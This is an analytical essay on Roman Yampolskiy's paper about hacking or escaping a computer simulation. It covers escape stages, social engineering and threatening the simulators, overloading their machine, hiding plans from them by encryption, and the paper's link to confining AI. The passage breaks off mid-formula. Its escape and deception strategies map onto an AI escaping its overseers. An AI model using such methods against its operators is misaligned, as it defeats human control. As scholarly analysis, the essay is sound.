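# Roman Yampolskiy's "How to Hack the Simulation?" on escaping a simulated world

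## What the paper asks and why anyone would want to escape

"How to Hack the Simulation?" is a paper by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on computer security and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). In the paper, which he posted online in October 2022, he asks whether we could escape from a computer simulation if we are living in one.

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we and the universe we observe are the product of a computer run by other beings, called the simulators. Base reality is the world that nobody is simulating. The modern debate goes back to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that at least one of three things must be true: nearly all civilisations like ours die out before they can simulate people in detail, nearly all of those that could do it choose not to, or we are almost certainly in a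 simulation. He did not argue that the third is the true one. London Futurists' *Hacking the simulation*, a podcast episode with Yampolskiy as the guest, summarises the reasoning. If civilisations survive and do run such simulations, the simulated ones vastly outnumber the originals, so a civilisation picked at random is very unlikely to be an original.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *Hacking the Simulation*, takes no position on which of the three is true. He asks whether generally intelligent agents in a virtual environment could break out of it, and he treats this as a problem in computer security. In that field, an exploit uses a flaw in a system to gain powers its designers did not intend. Yampolskiy considers only escape routes that resemble known attacks, which either exploit flaws in hardware or software or rely on social engineering (manipulating people into granting access). He leaves out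 meditation, psychedelic drugs, magic and religion, hoping to lend a very speculative subject some "gravitas".

How hard it would be to leave depends on the kind of simulation. In a partial simulation, outside beings are immersed in a computed world, like players in virtual reality, and switching it off might be enough to bring them back. In a full simulation, the computer produces the inhabitants along with their world, so they have no body elsewhere to wake up in. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024), notes that Bostrom's counting argument mainly supports the full kind, because wholly simulated people are probably easier to make in large numbers. So the simulation we have most reason to suspect is also the harder one to leave. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, to whom Chalmers is replying, suspects that felt experience may need real biology.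 If he is right, conscious beings like us could only be in a partial simulation, and we would have a better chance of getting out.

### Publication and forerunners

The preprint dates from 26 October 2022. A version on the philosophy archive PhilArchive, with revisions up to 12 January 2023, is titled "Hacking the Simulation: From the Red Pill to the Red Team". The red pill is the drug that wakes people from the simulated world in the film *The Matrix*. A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find its weak points. Yampolskiy also adapted the text into a magazine article, *Can we hack our way out of the universe?*, for the Institute of Art and Ideas, which publishes philosophy for a general audience. He kept the passage on motives almost word for word. A journal published the paper in 2023 as "How to Escape From the Simulation".

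That journal, Seeds of Science, specialises in speculative and non-traditional articles, which it sends to volunteer reviewers called gardeners. They receive each manuscript with the publication criteria and a short form, and can vote and comment or ignore it. Anyone may join, inside or outside academia, and the journal prints the best comments after the text. For this paper the editors also looked for reviewers on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss AI and rationality. Publication therefore shows that a self-selected group of readers thought the paper worth printing. Some of them may have been experts in security or philosophy, but the journal doesn't require expertise. The reviewers' version of the abstract described the paper's conclusion about confining AI as "an important theoretical result for AI safety research", but the version that Seeds of Science announced on publication omits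 those words.

Readers have not always been sure whether the paper is serious. In *How to Escape From the Simulation* (2025), a blogger admits to double-checking the publication date in case it was an April Fool's prank. Yampolskiy anticipated this reaction, complaining that some of the able people who think about escape are willing to publish on it only around the first of April.

Yampolskiy describes his paper as the first research paper on the subject, though he credits several forerunners. The earliest one he quotes at length is a story from a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the story, intelligent patterns called Cellticks evolve inside a huge run of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. They notice rare violations of the rule, caused by memory errors in an overheating machine, and use them to work out how the computer outside is built. They decode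 some of its operator's language and arrange cells to spell out a request for mail on the screen of the programmer, Newway, who answers and becomes a friend. Newway lets them translate themselves into the computer's machine code, stops the Life world they no longer need, and later mounts their computer on a moving platform with cameras and microphones.

This is an assisted escape, meaning one with help from someone outside. Yampolskiy found that nearly all the examples in the literature are of this type. He thinks an unassisted escape may also be possible, but much harder.

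The computer engineer Wei Dai posted to a mailing list under the heading "Escape from simulation" on 27 March 2004. In a follow-up, he asked what base reality is likely to be like and suggested giving simpler universes a higher prior probability, by the formula P(X) = n^(−K(X)). Here X is a possible universe, K(X) is the length of its shortest definition in a formal language of set theory, and n is the number of symbols in that language's alphabet. Each extra symbol in the definition divides the probability by n, so with an alphabet of ten symbols, a universe whose definition is three symbols longer than another's is a thousand times less likely to be the base one. The formula gives someone planning an escape a rough idea of the physics outside, but not a way to get out.

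George Hotz, a programmer known for hacking the iPhone and the PlayStation, gave a talk called "Jailbreaking the Simulation" at the South by Southwest festival in March 2019. He said that actions here can affect "the upper world" and that he wanted society to put its efforts into getting out. Yampolskiy says Hotz offered nothing anyone could act on. In 2016 the press reported private projects to fund an escape, but nothing public has come of them.

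### Degrees of escape

Yampolskiy describes escape as a series of stages. At first, the agents have no idea that their world is a simulation. Then they come to suspect it, and perhaps find evidence they can test. Next they find a glitch that recurs reliably enough to exploit, and use it to read information from outside. This might include the source code of their world and of themselves, which would let them alter both to some degree. Once they can also send information out, they can begin to deal with the simulators. Finally, they move their minds into some kind of body in base reality, where what they can do, including taking control of the simulators, is limited mainly by the local physics. The Cellticks complete most of these stages. We are at the stage of suspicion, without any evidence that has persuaded people generally.

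To help readers imagine the last step, Yampolskiy cites two experiments. In one, researchers gave a goldfish a vehicle that it could steer across dry land. In the other, they loaded the wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons into a Lego robot, and the simulated neurons drove the robot about. People outside did all the work in both cases, so the experiments bear on whether a nervous system can run an unfamiliar body but hardly on whether a mind could get there unaided. The worm experiment also raises a difficulty that Yampolskiy discusses only briefly. The robot received a copy of the worm's wiring, and the worm itself was not transferred. If a simulated person left in the same way, someone with her memories might wake up in base reality while she herself remained in the simulation. Yampolskiy writes that agents might upload their minds "and perhaps consciousness", but a great deal depends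 on whether consciousness would transfer.

Yampolskiy also includes two kinds of escape that most people who want to get out would not accept. He calls moving into a simulated world of our own making a "pseudo-escape", and he suggests that triggering a shutdown of our simulation might, from some points of view, be the ultimate escape.

Nested simulations pose another problem. If the computer that runs our world is itself part of a simulation, escaping ours leads only to the next level up. Yampolskiy concedes that it may be impossible to tell such a partial escape from a complete one, because the escapees could examine the new world only by means that it supplies. In base reality they would find strange physics, greater computing power and a friendly engineer who assures them that it is real, but a simulation could contain all of these too. They would have learned that the world they left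 was a simulation, but they would be as uncertain about the new world as they had been about the old one. Yampolskiy thinks this information would still make the escape worthwhile. He adds that if our own simulators turn us down, we might appeal to theirs.

### Motives and ethics

Yampolskiy gives many reasons for wanting to leave, some much stronger than others. One is knowledge, since the answers to questions about our origin and purpose may be common knowledge outside. Another is computing power. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a 2018 post that Yampolskiy cites, Wei_Dai argues that if every mathematically possible universe exists, simulations of ours probably run in universes far richer in computation, and we could probably leave some of those simulations. If we are simulated, base reality almost certainly has more computing power than we do, since it can run our world and presumably other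 things too, but the owners of the machines would decide whether newcomers could use any of it.

Safety is a third reason. A person outside would survive if the simulators ended the simulation, and might also survive a disaster within it, such as the loss of control over a superintelligence (an AI much more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task). But an escapee who lives on the simulators' hardware, as the Cellticks did at first, would still die if the simulators switched it off. Yampolskiy also hopes to reduce suffering. Someone who obtained the source code of the universe might repair it "at the root level", and if suffering could not be removed for everyone, individuals could at least escape it.

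Yampolskiy's most ambitious reason for escaping is that if this world is not real, only access to the real one would tell us what our terminal goals, the things we want for their own sake, ought to be. He argues that escape would then be a convergent instrumental goal, a step that serves almost any final aim, so every intelligent agent should want it. The argument from resources supports that conclusion fairly well, but the argument from terminal goals is much weaker. A woman who wants her children to flourish does not obviously have to want something else when she learns that they are simulated.

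Yampolskiy's ethical argument starts from the idea that simulators who include suffering in their software are doing something we would condemn. He holds that if the simulation is an experiment on conscious beings, its subjects should be free to withdraw. He suggests there might be a duty to rescue others from simulations, like the duty some people feel towards animals in factory farms. He also suggests that the victims of abusive simulators could claim a right to rebel, take revenge and even seize the simulators' world. People who build simulations with conscious inhabitants would owe them a way to avoid suffering and a way out.

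The comparison with a research subject works best for a partial simulation, where the subject had a life to go back to. A fully simulated person never enrolled and has nowhere to return to, so a right to leave would have to include a claim on the simulators for a body and a place to live. The claim to revenge also conflicts with any plan that relies on the simulators' sympathy. An escape could wrong people who had no part in it. Yampolskiy warns that anyone who obtained the source code could probably read other people's private thoughts and tamper with their preferences. He also mentions that the attempt might provoke a shutdown, which would affect everyone.

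### Is a simulated world fake?

Several of these motives assume that our world, if simulated, is "fake". Chalmers disagrees, because he thinks most of our beliefs are still true in a perfect simulation, one that reproduces a whole universe with great fidelity. Tables and other people exist in it, though they depend on an underlying computation. In his view, life there can also be roughly as good as life in an unsimulated world.

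If Chalmers is right, the appeal to true goals is much less convincing, and so is Yampolskiy's advice that anyone who wants to be effective should work on "the real world not the simulated one", because curing a disease here would be a real cure. Yampolskiy partly concedes this when he writes that "our suffering is real", since relief from real suffering is also real. The practical motives are unaffected, because computing power, protection from shutdown and an end to suffering are worth having whatever our world is made of. The wish for knowledge is weaker but remains, as curiosity about what lies beneath a world we already know a good deal about.

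Chalmers's claim covers perfect simulations, and two of his critics doubt that ours would be one. Susan Schneider suggests that superintelligent AIs might build simulations partly to deceive the people inside, and Eric Schwitzgebel that a simulation might contain only a single city, with false memories for anyone who seems to have travelled. In either case much of what we believe would be false, and finding out the truth would again be urgent. Chalmers answers that it is hard to keep a simulation small. A New Yorker who comes home from San Francisco has detailed memories of the place, and to produce them the computer needs a detailed model of the city and the people she met there, so the simulation has to include more of the world. He admits that we cannot always rule out very brief simulations, and he treats deception as a reason to doubt some of our beliefs but not all of them. This seems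 a good reply to Schwitzgebel, but a weaker one to the possibility of a deceiver with plenty of computing power.

On Chalmers's view, then, leaving a simulation is like emigrating. It makes sense if the other world is richer or safer, but nobody here can check whether it is. Yampolskiy writes that if someone designed our world for our well-being, it may be significantly better than base reality.

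### What Yampolskiy has said since

The paper reports other people's estimates of the probability that we are simulated, including 20 to 50% from Bostrom, below 50% from the astronomer David Kipping and more than 99.9999999% from Elon Musk, but not Yampolskiy's own. He gave his in 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), saying he knew never to say 100% but that the probability was "pretty close to that". Asked whether escape was possible, he replied, "I'm still here, but yes." In April, Seddon (2026) reported in *AI expert explains why he is 'very close to certainty'* that Yampolskiy had told the podcaster Steven Bartlett much the same about the odds. Jaimungal, introducing another 2026 interview, *We're Simulated. AI Is Conscious. And We Can't Win*, uses the milder "probably".

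None of these interviews makes escape much more likely. The chance that we get out is the chance that we are in a simulation multiplied by the chance of finding an exit if we are, and being nearly certain of the first does not change the second. Yampolskiy made this point in the paper, where he called the first figure only an upper bound and said the chance of finding a way out was probably "a lot lower".

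Yampolskiy's wish to know has persisted. On 1 September 2026, Nate Hagens, host of The Great Simplification, asked him what he cared about most in the world. "I want to know what's true, what's real," he answered, and if that meant hacking the simulation, "so be it". Earlier in the conversation, he had called for a permanent ban on building general superintelligence, though he had told Fridman he would want its help with hacking the simulation.

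## Yampolskiy's case that a way out could be found

Yampolskiy is hopeful because most software has bugs. He reasons that if our world runs on software, it probably has bugs too, and we should be able to exploit them. He could have strengthened his case by pointing out that the simulators have to close every hole, while the people inside need to find only one and can keep looking for as long as the simulation runs. A thousand independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

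Attempts on the same system are not independent, though. If the simulators have built a sound barrier, every attempt fails for the same reason, so repeated attempts don't improve the odds. Many bugs are also useless to an attacker. But flawless code might not be enough to keep us in, because attackers can target the hardware. Kim and colleagues, whom Yampolskiy cites, showed in 2014 that a program can flip bits in parts of a memory chip it has no permission to access by repeatedly reading the neighbouring rows.

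### Hacking Super Mario World from the inside

Yampolskiy's main example of rewriting a world from within is a hack of the Nintendo game Super Mario World. In March 2016 a gamer known as SethBling put a new program into a running copy of the game on an unmodified console, using only the controllers. Hackaday's *Hacking Flappy Bird By Playing Mario* (2016) describes the steps. He began with a glitch that puts Mario into a power-up state the designers never defined, and then stopped the game's timer. Dropping a mushroom now wrote Mario's horizontal position into memory as a number, so SethBling could choose what to write by choosing where Mario stood. At first he found the exact pixel by comparing Mario with the background. His first few bytes made the coin counter display Mario's position. He then wrote a small loader that took in a byte each time Mario did a spin-jump, and used it to enter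 a simple version of the mobile game Flappy Bird.

The whole program was 331 bytes, by SethBling's count, as reported in *This 'Super Mario World' Hacker Wins* (Hackett, 2016). Yampolskiy, quoting Wikipedia, says it took under an hour. CGMagazine's *YouTuber Manually Creates Flappy Bird in Super Mario World* reports that the live broadcast lasted about an hour and a half.

SethBling's Mario hack required a bug, in-game actions that affect memory, knowledge of the memory layout, and the precision to put Mario on the right pixel. Yampolskiy argues that because Mario's movements wrote the code, a sufficiently intelligent Mario could discover the hack and carry it out himself. Yampolskiy assumes that Mario's actions write to the same memory locations as the controllers do.

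An intelligent Mario would have the bug, since it is part of his world, and with patience he could probably manage the precision. It is more doubtful that he could perform all the actions, because SethBling also plugged in extra controllers and held down several of their buttons, which nothing Mario does in the game can do. Most of all, Mario would lack the knowledge. In his notes, SethBling tells the player to glitch four berries and take a hit from an enemy so that Yoshi, Mario's dinosaur, runs off the screen. Someone who understands the console's memory can see why this works, but to Mario it would look as arbitrary as the ancient spell that Yampolskiy prints beside it, which calls for a lion cub's blood and three-year-old wine.

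Mario would have trouble learning the layout by experiment. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a simulated Atari processor as if it were a brain. They could read the state of all 3,510 transistors while it ran classic games, yet by Yampolskiy's account they learned very little about how it works. A character in one of those games would not see any transistors. Guessing would not help much, since 331 bytes can be filled in about 10^797 ways and CGMagazine reports that the smallest error could crash the game. Unlike SethBling, Mario would remember nothing after a crash, so he could not use what he had learned when starting again.

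Even if Mario succeeded, he would still be inside the console. In 2017 SethBling and Cooper Harasyn installed an editor that reloads from a saved game and lets a player give Mario telekinesis, a great power that is useful only in Mario's world. The console outputs only picture and sound, so to affect anything beyond the game, Mario would probably have to write a message on the screen and hope that the player answered.

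### Reconnaissance

We know even less about how our own world works than Mario could learn about his, so Yampolskiy's survey of escape routes begins with learning more about it. He would first try to work out the simulation's purpose, because that affects how well its builders are likely to have secured it. A prison or a site for testing dangerous minds would probably have several layers of security. He expects much less security in a simulation built for entertainment, for historical research, or to generate experiences so that the simulators can enjoy the best ones. The simulation might even be an escape game whose builders want to see who gets out.

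Our world is compatible with nearly all of these purposes, so the actual one is hard to infer. A simulation run for entertainment wouldn't necessarily have weak defences either. In 2021, the operators of the online game New World disabled all forms of wealth transfer after a gold exploit was discovered, according to a news report Yampolskiy cites. Yampolskiy also asks whether our simulation is full or partial, but he proposes no test to find out.

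Physical traces are a more definite thing to look for. Yampolskiy cites, without evaluating it, *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), in which Beane, Davoudi and Savage calculated what one kind of trace would look like. Physicists already simulate the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, by replacing continuous space and time with a lattice, a grid of separate points. They simulate regions only a few femtometres across. A femtometre (10^−15 metres) is a little less than the width of a proton. Beane and colleagues supposed that someone is simulating our whole universe in the same way, on a cubic grid, and asked what its inhabitants could observe.

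A cubic grid is not the same in every direction, because neighbouring points are closer together along an edge than along a diagonal. Particles of low energy have wavelengths far longer than the spacing, so to them space is effectively smooth. A particle with a wavelength close to the spacing would behave differently depending on which way it was going. The grid would also limit how much energy any particle could have, roughly by

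E_max ≈ ħc/b

where b is the spacing, c the speed of light and ħ the reduced Planck constant. The most energetic particles we observe are cosmic rays, which reach about 10^11 gigaelectronvolts, or around a hundred billion times the energy contained in a proton's mass. A grid that allows such energies must have a spacing of no more than about 10^−12 femtometres.

Cosmic rays become scarcer near that energy. The usual explanation is that protons above it lose energy in collisions with the microwave radiation that fills space. If the grid caused the drop, the arrival directions of the most energetic rays would show the symmetry of a cube. If the grid's spacing is much smaller than the bound, the collisions limit the particles' energy before the grid can, and we see no sign of the grid.

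The test therefore works only for a fairly coarse grid, and Beane and colleagues assumed that ours is an early simulation that uses the least computationally demanding methods. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, doubts that superintelligent simulators would be so crude, and thinks a uniform grid across the observable universe would waste enormous amounts of computing. The lattice paper's estimates support him, since the computing required grows roughly as L^5/b^6, where L is the width of the simulated region and b is the grid spacing, so halving the spacing multiplies it by 64. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, objects that physicists would have noticed space-time "pixels" long ago, because they would break known symmetries. That is a good argument against large pixels, but the cosmic-ray bound does not rule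 out smaller ones.

Beane and colleagues mention in a footnote that if observations fit a simulation, it would be interesting to consider communicating with the simulator, or even controlling the simulation. But finding the grid would give us only a little of the knowledge that Mario lacks. We would know something about how the simulators store space but still have no way to change what they store.

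### Persuading the simulators

Yampolskiy thinks the easiest way out would be to use social engineering on a simulator who knows the simulation's design. He admits that this is unusually hard here, since we know nothing about the society outside, have no device to communicate through, and probably don't know the language.

Most proposals begin with attracting the simulators' attention. The writer Eliott Edge suggests a monument to tell them that we suspect they are there, perhaps a black and white monolith or a large statue of Morpheus from *The Matrix*. Chalmers has suggested writing books about simulations, or building some, but he adds that this may not work if the simulators are AIs that aren't paying attention. If they are watching, we might appeal to their pity by showing that we know what we are and that we suffer. The economist Robin Hanson advises being entertaining and praiseworthy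 to keep one's simulation running, and Yampolskiy thinks this would also make the simulators more inclined to help. In a 2017 blog post, Lorenzo Barberis Canonico proposes that we get the simulators talking and give them a reason to want us in their world. They would then have to do the hardest part, which is working out how to bring us there.

Acausal trade would not require a communication channel. Two parties who cannot communicate each work out what the other would do, and each keeps its side of a bargain because it expects the other to do the same. For example, we might resolve to free any conscious beings we simulate, on the theory that simulators who reason as we do will have resolved to free us. Yampolskiy discusses the idea in only one sentence. It would work only if the simulators reasoned enough like us for our choices to be evidence about theirs, and if they wanted something we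 could provide.

We could also threaten the simulators. Yampolskiy takes this idea from Paul Almond, who in 2010 imagined a prisoner threatening to simulate a huge number of people like his captor, each in the captor's present position, and torture them all unless the captor lets him go. The captor cannot tell whether he is the original or one of the copies. If there are a million copies, all with the same experiences, he may conclude that he is almost certainly a copy and should give in. Yampolskiy concedes that we have no obvious way to carry out such a threat, because we know so little about the simulators. We would also have to run the copies on the simulators' own hardware, where the simulators could presumably inspect them or switch them off. And threatening torture would make it harder for us to win sympathy.

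In the fiction that Yampolskiy collects, escapees depend heavily on those outside the simulation. In a 2008 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, humans trick their slow-witted simulators into giving them internet access, then get someone to mix the contents of some vials, which assemble into tiny machines. Greg Egan's simulated people, the Phites, break out through laboratory equipment that their creator provided. Yampolskiy's one example of an unassisted escape is an anonymous forum post from 2014, in which simulated humans take over an alien computer network and email out the designs for a printer that can make living bodies. Even that escape would fail if the aliens didn't unknowingly help by building the printers.

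### Overloading the machine

Other routes need no cooperation, because they rely on making the computer fail. Murat Demirbas, who blogs about distributed computing, proposed one as an April Fools' joke in 2019. Data centres save money by putting many customers on each machine, assuming they won't all be busy at once. If the simulators do the same with people, 100 million of us could do nothing for a while, perhaps by meditating, until the system had packed far too many of us together. Then we would all do something demanding at the same time. The overloaded machines might start to skip checks, and we could then try to break the rules, for instance by catching a ball before anyone throws it.

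An overloaded machine might just slow down, however, and we would not notice, because our clocks and thoughts would slow down too.

The writer Gwern Branwen suggests using up the simulators' computing power by running every possible program. Some programs never finish, so we would run the first for one step, then the first two for a step each, then the first three, and so on, so that none of them blocked the rest. The simulators could not easily fake the results, because no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. The astrophysicist Caleb Scharf, in *Could We Force the Universe to Crash?*, proposes building simulations whose inhabitants build their own simulations, until the chain needs more memory than is available. He expects simulators to anticipate this. They might make it mysteriously impossible for us to build simulated universes, or secretly show us recordings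 from other runs. Bostrom thinks they could also stop any civilisation that began to use too much computing power.

These schemes work only if the simulation saves computing power by leaving out detail until someone looks. If the computer already calculates every atom, simulating a busy microchip takes no more work than simulating an idle one, so even our heaviest computing adds nothing to the load.

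Canonico would instead give the computer something it cannot compute, such as the paradox of a time traveller who kills his own grandfather, but this would require a time machine. All the overload schemes also share the weakness that crashing the simulation is not the same as escaping it. A crash might wake the players in a partial simulation, but in a full one it would probably end our existence, unless somebody outside chose to take us out first.

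### Copying an AI's way out

In another of Canonico's plans, we build a replica of our universe, put an artificial general intelligence inside, watch how it escapes, and then either use the same method ourselves or leave with the AI.

A replica of our world could copy its physics only as far as we understand it, and could not copy the simulators' code or hardware at all. An AI that broke out of the replica would have found a fault in our programming or chips, which the simulators' machine might not have. We might still learn general methods, such as how to recognise from inside which oddities are worth pursuing. Yampolskiy also hopes that carrying out many assisted escapes might encourage our own simulators to do the same for us. In a footnote, he suggests that students extract the code that controls a turtle-like enemy from a Mario game and load it into a turtle-shaped robot.

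### Quantum experiments as probes

Yampolskiy's own plan is to look for exploitable effects in quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller things. He thinks this is our best chance because we cannot read or write the simulation's source code and don't know whether our appeals reach anyone. He regards every new quantum experiment as an attempt to hack the simulation. Physicists would collect strange effects, such as particles that are in two states at once or that stay correlated over long distances, and then combine them into sequences, much as SethBling combined small glitches. An effect that they could scale up from particles to everyday objects would count as an exploit. AI already designs some quantum experiments, and Yampolskiy expects it to take over more of the search. He thinks a superintelligence may eventually find what we could not. Before telling it to break us out, he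 would ask it for very strong evidence that we are not already in base reality.

Yampolskiy starts with quantum physics because its oddities look to him like glitches or shortcuts in the simulators' system. According to Calum Chace, who interviewed him for the London Futurists podcast, the effects of observation in quantum physics remind Yampolskiy of video games. Many games draw only what the player is looking at, and in quantum experiments, particles often seem to have no definite properties until someone measures them.

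David Wood, the chair of London Futurists, admires much of the paper but rejects this reading. In *Bursting out of Confinement*, Wood (2023) calls it a "simulator of the gaps" argument, by analogy with crediting God for whatever science has not yet explained. He prefers Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. Under that interpretation, observation has no special power, so there is no glitch to explain. Aaronson similarly criticizes people who treat a profound feature of reality as a set of "defects in programming".

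Yampolskiy could answer that his plan doesn't need quantum effects to be evidence of a simulation. He supposes that we are in one and asks where to look for a way out. The smallest scale is a sensible place to look because the workings of a computed world might show there. It also doesn't matter that quantum mechanics follows exact laws. SethBling's glitches are lawful too, since they happen every time a player performs the right steps, and an intelligent Mario might take them for physics.

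I think this is a fair defence of the search, but it doesn't support Yampolskiy's claim that quantum effects look like glitches. He writes that the simulation hypothesis is arguably the best-fitting interpretation of quantum results. The comparison with video games is also weaker than it looks, because games leave things undrawn to save computing power, whereas simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer can take exponentially more of it. Simulators with quantum computers wouldn't need that extra computing power, but they would also have less reason to leave things undrawn. The experiments that Yampolskiy lists as looking like hacks, including one that he describes as modifying the past, all came out as quantum theory predicts. Without the claim about glitches, his plan is to keep doing fundamental physics and watch for anything that gives us unexpected powers, which takes little extra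 effort but which physicists would do anyway.

### Attempts that have already failed

Yampolskiy also lists things that people have tried without any measurable effect. They include prayer, magical thinking, announcing "I no longer consent to being in a simulation", and breaking one's routine with a sudden trip somewhere new. Torture and other cruelty have not made the simulators intervene. Neither Bitcoin mining, which uses huge amounts of computing power, nor the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, has crashed the simulation.

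We can learn very little from these failures. We would expect them if we are not in a simulation, but also if nobody is watching the simulation, if the watchers don't care, or if the computer running it has capacity to spare. Refusing consent could work only if the simulators were listening and had agreed to honour the request. The collider was a weak test because cosmic rays have been striking the atmosphere for billions of years, and the most energetic of them collide with far more energy than the collider's particles. Yampolskiy allows that bitcoin mining may not have been demanding enough. No failure could count against a method if, as he suggests is possible, an attempt did cause a shutdown and the simulators then restarted the world with better security and no memory of it.

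To explain why our attempts may keep failing, Yampolskiy quotes a commenter who thinks we imagine the simulators as too much like ourselves. They may not use what we would call computers, and they may not be fallible enough to leave glitches we could notice. If the commenter is right, this also weakens Yampolskiy's reason for hope, because the only software we know to be full of bugs was written by humans.

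## The case that escape is impossible or too dangerous to try

### Simulators who can edit and rewind

Bostrom also doubts that the simulators would leave us any glitches to find. He expects them to be superintelligent, with eons to perfect their methods and direct digital access to every simulated brain. If someone did notice an anomaly, the simulators could edit her memory of it, or reload the simulation from a save point and run it again. He points out that our brains usually keep us from realising that we are dreaming, however strange the dream. He also distrusts reports of glitches, because hallucination, faulty memory and fraud would produce such reports whether or not we live in a simulation.

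Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, argue that quantum physics would probably not keep our thoughts private from the simulators. If the simulation runs on an ordinary computer, the simulators can copy everything without disturbing it. If it runs on a quantum computer, measurement disturbs what it measures, so indiscriminate snooping would appear as unexplained noise in our most precise experiments. But the simulators could look only at our brains. Quantum states in the brain last at most 10^−13 seconds, and the fastest processes in neurons take more than 10^−7 seconds, so thoughts almost certainly consist of ordinary, non-quantum information with many redundant copies. The simulators could read a tiny sample and reconstruct the rest.

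Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard then consider how we might hide from the simulators by building our own simulated worlds, running them on an encrypted quantum computation and moving our minds into them. The simulators could defeat this by pausing our world, disconnecting the part of their machine that carries our data, and wiring it to their own unencrypted circuit. They could catch the escaping minds on the way and put them in another simulation, where they would think they were safe. Angry simulators could instead put them in "a simulated hell."

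Yampolskiy cites Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard when he suggests that keeping our escape plans secret through quantum encryption "may be a good idea", but they show that this would fail. The simulators might not even need to rewire anything, because they could read a plan in someone's brain before she encrypted it. The paper better supports Yampolskiy's other use of it, as a source for the warning that the simulators might punish us for trying to escape.

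Still, simulators who can change anything in a computer may not know what is happening in it. The owner of an ordinary computer can rewrite every bit of its memory, but intruders still get in because she doesn't know which bits to check. In Moravec's story, Newway had complete power over the Cellticks but did not know they existed until they wrote to him. Rewinding also has limits, because reloading a saved state does not erase a message that has already reached another machine or a simulator's mind. So an escape could succeed against simulators with total control if they were slow to notice it. Bostrom's simulators would notice quickly, but we don't know that ours would be like his.

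Dan Bruiger (2023), in *A Refutation of the Simulation Argument*, argues that if the simulators can overwrite a character's brain whenever they like, the character is not an agent but a "patient", someone to whom things are done. On this view, a simulated person could no more plan an escape than a character in a novel could. But simulators who can intervene may rarely do so, and a prisoner whose jailer could drug him at any moment can still make his own plans. Like Godfrey-Smith, Bruiger doubts that consciousness can exist without a living body. If it can't, we are not in a full simulation. He admits that he has not "strictly proven or disproven anything".

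Bruiger is more persuasive about resources. We might build ever better instruments to expose the simulation, and eventually a planet-sized computer, but all of it would run on the simulators' machine. He therefore expects the simulators to keep their advantage.

### Detecting and understanding the machine

Even if nobody is watching, we may be unable to learn what we need to know to escape. Yampolskiy concedes that there is no general way to detect whether one is in a virtual world. He cites a 2009 proof by Shay Gueron and Jean-Pierre Seifert that, under a standard model, no program can always tell whether it is running on a real computer or in a virtual machine, which is a program that imitates a whole computer so that other software can run inside it. Malicious software does detect some virtual machines in practice, often by timing operations that they perform slowly. But this method needs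 a clock that the virtual machine doesn't control, and every clock we have is inside our world.

Wilson, Dickey and colleagues (2022), in *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability*, make the point about clocks precise. They describe an outer computer with a long memory tape, which simulates an inner machine on one stretch of it. The inner machine can read and write only that stretch, while the outer computer does its working elsewhere. The inner machine's clock advances one tick each time the outer computer finishes calculating the inner machine's next state, whether that takes nine steps or nine billion. Wilson and colleagues prove that the inner machine cannot compute how many steps or how much memory the outer computer uses, unless the outer computer supplies the answer. They also conjecture that proving our universe is a simulation is undecidable,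 meaning that no procedure could settle the question.

They have not proved the conjecture, and their theorem is less of an obstacle to a hacker than it sounds. The inner machine fails because Wilson and colleagues define it as unable to read the outer computer's workings. But exploits often reach memory that the designers meant to protect, as when Kim and colleagues flipped bits in neighbouring rows of a chip. The theorem therefore applies to a perfectly isolated simulation, and we don't know whether ours would be one. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard describe how an imperfectly isolated simulation might leak information. If radiation struck some parts of the simulators' hardware more than others, we could learn something about the machine from the resulting errors in our physics, much as the Cellticks did from memory errors.

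People who found the machine would still have to understand it, and Jonas and Kording's experiment on the Atari processor suggests how hard that could be. They applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand completely, so that they could check what the methods revealed. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. In one test they disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain damage, and checked whether each game would still start. Some transistors were essential to only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that have nothing to do with any particular game, but a neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded from the test that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

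Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although their function is not to represent brightness. Other analyses detected real features, such as the chip's clock signal, but didn't explain how the chip works.

But Jonas and Kording were criticizing the methods, and the chip can be understood. They could simulate it only because other people had photographed a real one and worked out its circuits from the images. We can't photograph the simulators' hardware, so we would be worse off than either group. Still, hackers often exploit systems they only partly understand, so our ignorance makes an exploit harder to find but doesn't rule one out.

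### The risk of a shutdown

If we could find a flaw in the simulation, we might do better to leave it alone. Preston Greene (2018) argues in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that merely testing whether we are in a simulation could end the world. Beane and colleagues proposed such a test using cosmic rays.

The philosopher Greene starts from the reasons people might simulate their own past. A researcher who wants to know what caused the First World War needs many runs with slightly different starting conditions, while someone who wants to watch the war for fun needs only one or a few. So if we are in a simulation of this kind, Greene thinks it is at least as likely to be for research as for entertainment. A research simulation is useful only while its inhabitants behave as people in base reality would. If they discover they are simulated and history changes course, the data are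 worthless, unless the researchers wanted to study that discovery. Programmers today usually stop and restart a faulty program, which is simpler and safer than repairing it as it runs, and the simulators might do the same with our simulation.

A test that found nothing would tell us very little, because a good simulation would also produce normal results. Greene compares the experiment to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. In symbols, let p be the chance that the test reveals a simulation, K the value of knowing, t the chance that the simulators then shut us down, and D the loss if they do. Leaving aside the small value of finding nothing, the test is worth

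p(K − tD)

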